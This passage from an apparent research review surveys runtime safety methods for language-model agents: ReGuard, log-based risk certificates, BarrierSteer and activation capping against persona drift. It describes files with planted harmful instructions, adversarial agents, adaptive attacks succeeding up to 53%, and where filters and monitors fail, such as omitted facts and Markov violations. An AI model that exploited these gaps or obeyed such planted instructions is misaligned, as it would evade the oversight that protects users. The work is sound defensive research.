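| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the policy given the true position, but it overestimated its fallback, rejecting only 56% of the actions after which that fallback would fail. The target in this reach-avoid problem was the end of the course, so "recovery" here means finishing safely rather than returning to familiar states.

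Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for three Llama models of different sizes, without retraining it for each. All three had a higher success rate with ReGuard than with the other guardrails. A guardrail modelled on LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger instead of helping the car finish.

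Giving that classifier a good fallback policy barely helped. The fallback completed 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout, but the classifier had learned to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash. By the time it handed over control, the car often could no longer avoid the obstacle. ReGuard avoids much of this problem because it learns when to intervene from what its own fallback can achieve.

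In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the same small model without safety training succeeded from five. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, without extra training. The test shows that a model can learn a safety value from web pages, but eight carts are too few to show how much the training helps.

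In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. When the driver's intended action seemed unsafe, ReGuard wrote a sentence of advice. This raised the share of successful runs from 44.9% to 64.2% and reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that listened only to advice that sounded urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6% and failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the test measured whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what to do.

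Training took between 66 and 150 hours on one graphics processor for each test, and the result has no formal guarantee. The need for a simulator is a larger obstacle. An agent can overspend thousands of times in a simulated shop, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no simulator with reliable outcomes.

If a good simulator exists, it can also check actions during the task, as the F-16's collision avoidance system does. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before a target took effect, a program copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine safety limits. If the simulation broke a limit, the program kept the last accepted target.

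In some runs, the language model abandoned the required purity. The check reduced the worst accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77, but the column settled slightly off its target and stayed there. Rosenthal calls this "containment without recovery". Changing one line of the prompt removed the cause, which had appeared in six of ten runs. The check also had an advantage it would lack in a real plant, because the column it protected was a copy of the simulator the check used.

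### A risk bound computed from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) needs no simulator. It reduces the agent's whole transcript to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write to files and has received confirmation. Four such facts give at most 16 states. The actions are types of tool call, plus a HALT action that hands the task to a person. Failure is any state in which irreversible harm has occurred.

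If the probability P of each result were known, the highest possible chance of harm within the next k calls would be

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of [ sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′) ]

where V is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after HALT. In the safety Bellman equation, the maximum picks the agent's safest action. Here it picks the most dangerous action that the filter permits. The bound therefore holds for any language model behind the filter, including one that has drifted from its goal or followed a malicious instruction. An operator can also switch to a new model without recalculating.

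The probabilities have to be estimated from logs of earlier runs. For each combination of state and action, the engineer lists the m results that the call could have and decides in advance to use the first n observations. Deciding in advance matters because how often an agent makes a call depends on how earlier calls turned out. With a confidence of 1 − δ, the true probabilities for every combination lie within a distance

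β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2) R / δ ) )

of the observed frequencies, where R is the number of combinations and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. If a combination has fewer than n observations, the method discards the estimate and allows any probabilities for the listed results.

The robust version of the recursion then takes the worst case twice:

V_k(s) = max over permitted a of { max over P in the confidence set of [ sum over s′ of P(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′) ] }

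The inner maximum is easy to calculate. It shifts up to β/2 of the probability from the safest results to the most dangerous one.

Consider a state in which an agent can use two tools, "archive" and "delete". The logs contain 4,000 uses of "archive" in this state, none of them harmful, but the engineer cannot rule out that it might destroy a file. With m = 2, R = 20 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.058, so the chance of harm from one call could be as high as 0.029. If a harmless call leaves the agent in the same state, the bound for two calls is

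0.029 + 0.971 × 0.029 = 0.057

and for ten calls it is 0.25. Getting it below 0.05 for ten calls would take about 128,000 harmless uses. "Delete" never appears in the logs for this state. If destroying a file is one of its listed results, the method assumes it will happen, so V is 1 for as long as the filter permits "delete".

The program builds a filter by first permitting every action, then forbidding one at a time until the bound falls within the risk budget. It gives priority to forbidding actions that add a lot of risk and that the task seldom needs. HALT is always permitted, so some filter always meets the budget, even if that filter permits only HALT.

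Baheri and Wei first checked the bound on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. One filter had a certified risk of 0.072 and a true worst-case risk of 0.009. Across 200 sets of simulated logs, the true risk never exceeded the bound.

They then built filters for an agent working with files, using 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A "plug-in" filter took the observed frequencies as exact, so it treated the unseen dangers as impossible. It certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversary whose actions passed through it caused harm every time. The robust filter forbade 4 of 96 combinations of state and action and stopped the adversary completely, while the scripted agent still completed 99% of its tasks. A simpler rule, which forbade any combination observed fewer than ten times, was also safe but forbade 77.

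The robust filter's certified risk was also zero because, under the engineer's list of possible results, no sequence of permitted calls leads to harm. As the "archive" example shows, 4,000 observations of a possibly harmful call could not justify such a low figure. If the list omits a result that can happen, the guarantee fails.

### Behind the filter

Baheri and Wei tested this filter with seven controllers: the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 models at two settings each. Each controller attempted the task 150 times, and in 39 of the 150 a file contained a planted instruction to do harm. None of the 1,050 attempts ended in an unsafe outcome. The table shows four of the seven controllers.

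| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3B model's success rate rose because it could choose again after the filter blocked a forbidden call. The model tended to change file permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked that call, the model often went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Only a fourth blocked call in a row triggered HALT. The 1.5B model never found an alternative, so all its attempts ended in a halt.

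Any recovery in this experiment therefore came from the language model. The filter's fallback is to stop, which limits harm but does not return the agent to its task or repair what it has already done. The theory also assumes that stopping is always safe, which is reasonable for an agent editing files but not for one driving a car. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) makes the general point that a filter that only refuses actions can block wrong ones without being able to make the agent take a right one.

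Whether a monitor prompts an agent again or halts it affects both safety and usefulness. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for simulated household agents. Prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it had completed without a monitor. The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. ProbGuard also uses true-or-false facts and logs, but it estimates what the agent will probably do next, not the worst it could do. Its estimate may therefore be wrong for a new model, or for the same model after it has drifted.

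### The Markov assumption

The log-based guarantee depends on the Markov assumption, which here means that the chosen facts and the current call alone determine the probabilities of what happens next. Suppose an agent edits a settings file and later runs a "deploy" command that reads it. If the chosen facts don't include the edit, safe and dangerous deployments share the same state, and the logs may contain only safe ones.

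Baheri and Wei show that the guarantee survives a small violation at a price. If the rest of the transcript can shift the probabilities by at most η, the bound for T calls rises by at most

Tη / 2

For ten calls and η = 0.01, that is 0.05, as much as the whole risk budget in the file experiment.

Engineers can test the assumption by checking whether the result of a call depends on the state before last. The test can show that a set of facts is inadequate. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact recording confirmation, it found a problem in four of the seven combinations that had enough data. But the test can miss large violations, so passing it doesn't prove that the facts are adequate. On the grid, chance alone could produce apparent shifts of up to 0.17. A real shift of that size over 16 calls could add 1.36 to the bound, making it useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

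Some facts are also hard to establish. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of whether a message contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can determine. The same applies to whether an agent is still pursuing its assigned goal. Without that information, a filter would let an agent that has drifted from its goal keep buying the wrong stocks, because each purchase is a permitted call.

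### Steering the activations

When a language model processes a token, each layer computes a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers. Text generation can therefore be treated as a path through the space of hidden states, like a robot's path through a latent space. The failure set is the region associated with harmful text, and the fallback is a small change to the hidden state.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, trained a safety value on such paths. The margin came from an offensive-language classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The method detected offensive responses more accurately than two earlier methods based on control theory. But the value describes what the model will write if nobody intervenes, so a negative value means the model is on course to write offensive text, though intervention might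 still prevent it. The state is also incomplete because it contains only one layer's output for the latest token, while the model chooses its next token using stored information about all the earlier ones.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use a control barrier function instead. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains a function b to be positive on hidden states from safe responses and negative on those from harmful ones. Every token of a harmful response counts as harmful in training, even if the response begins innocently. At each new token, a filter looks for the movement u that solves

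minimise ‖u − (h_t − h_{t−1})‖² subject to ∇b(h_t) · u ≥ −αb(h_t)

where h_t is the current hidden state and h_{t−1} the previous one. This has the same form as the filter for a robot, except that the dynamics are an assumption. The method treats the hidden state as if it moved exactly as the filter dictates, in any direction and at any speed. In reality, the network computes the next hidden state from the next token and the rest of the context.

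Under that assumption, Tran and colleagues prove that a state inside the learned safe set stays there and that a state outside approaches it. At the default strength, α = 0.01, a state outside has to reduce its violation by only about 1% per token. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the learned function b, not the text. If b is positive for a hidden state that leads to harmful text, the filter can satisfy the theorem while the model writes that text. Latent filters on robots have the same weakness because they also depend on a learned classifier.

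The experimental results are stronger than the theory. For four models, BarrierSteer reduced the average success rate of a standard set of attacks to between 0% and 1.3%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded in 2% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. General knowledge scores hardly changed. Mathematics scores also hardly changed for three of the models, but fell from 25% to 13% for the smallest. Stronger steering made that model refuse many more harmless requests. The tests covered single responses, not long tasks in which an agent uses tools.

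### Persona drift

BarrierSteer moves a model away from harmful states. Another approach keeps the model near its usual states, which is closer to returning it to a trained region. Training gives a language model a default character, usually a helpful assistant, and persona drift occurs when the model departs from that character during a conversation.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift in three open-weight models. They had each model answer questions as itself and in up to 275 other roles, such as a pirate or a ghost. They subtracted the average activation for the other roles from the average for the default assistant, and called this direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along the axis shows how close it is to its usual character.

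The models stayed near their usual position in simulated conversations about coding and writing. They moved away from it when users described emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. The user's latest message largely predicted the model's new position, but only weakly predicted how far the model had moved since its last response. The new position seems to depend more on the current message than on the previous position, which suggests that an ordinary request can bring the model back. In one example, a model that had accepted a criminal role returned to its usual range after several practical questions. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

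Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with activation capping. At several layers, a program replaces the activation h with

h − v · min{ h · v − τ, 0 }

where v is the direction of the axis, with length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted position. If τ is 10 and the model is at 7, the program moves it to 10. At 12, the program does nothing. This is like a barrier with b = h · v − τ, except that the program corrects the whole violation at once. The best setting put τ near the assistant's average position. It reduced harmful responses to requests that used role-play by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability.

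But moving the activation back does not always restore the behaviour. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift in recordings of real coding sessions, some with thousands of agent steps. At various points they copied the context and asked the model a personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was. Many models that normally answer that they have no preferences named a favourite. On a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behaviour, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length.

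The drift usually appeared early and did not build up. Summarising the context to save space, which coding agents do in long sessions, did not remove it. A reminder of about 78 tokens brought most models back to near the top of the scale. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. The size of the drift depends on which language model does the scoring. Claude Sonnet 5, tested on all 57 sessions, showed no clear drift when the scores from two judge models were combined.

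When Ding, Yu and colleagues pushed Qwen3-32B back along the Assistant Axis, its activations returned towards their usual position but its answers became slightly less assistant-like. *Social Priors* (2026) similarly reports that capping activations did not change the behaviour under study in models that extra training had moved along the axis. Lu and colleagues' success with harmful role-play therefore does not show that the axis controls every kind of drift.

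Persona drift also differs from drift away from a task, because an agent can sound less like an assistant and still do its work well. In *ContextEcho*, models given part of a real coding session chose the details of their next tool call more accurately than models given an unrelated session, probably because the context contained useful information about the task.

### What the methods need and what agents supply

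| Method | State | Dynamics | Safe set | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | Text the agent has received | Simulator | Acceptable outcomes are still achievable | Learned safe action |
| Log-based filter | A few true-or-false facts | Probabilities from logs | Risk of irreversible harm is within budget | Ask again, then halt |
| BarrierSteer | Hidden state of one layer | Assumed to follow the filter | A learned classifier predicts safe text | Small change to the hidden state |
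| Activation capping | Position along one axis | None | Usual range of the assistant | Return to the edge of the range |

Logs are the easiest data to collect from agents, because the software around them can record every call and result. Ordinary logs are enough for the log-based filter, which forbids anything absent from the logs that could cause harm. They are less useful for learning how to recover, because a log of careful runs contains few bad states and few ways out of them. ReGuard gets examples of both from a simulator. Coding agents come closest to having a simulator, since engineers can copy files and run commands in isolation, but the copy does not include customers or outside services.

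The activation methods need access to the network's internal computations. A model's developer and anyone who runs an open-weight model have this access, but a company that uses a closed model over the internet usually doesn't. Lu and colleagues tested only models that were not at the frontier and had no reasoning training.

A fallback with a predictable effect is easier to find for a robot than for a language-model agent. Full braking slows a car by a known amount, but researchers can only measure the effect of changing a model's hidden state or asking it to try again by running experiments. HALT has a predictable effect, but it leaves the agent in its current state.

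Recovery also requires a target. The reach-avoid value W needs a margin that is positive in the trained region, and nobody has defined one for an agent's context and files together. ReGuard's driving test used the end of the course as its target, and the log-based filter has no target to reach. Activation capping does have a target, the model's usual range, but it does not change the agent's files, sent messages or mistaken plans.
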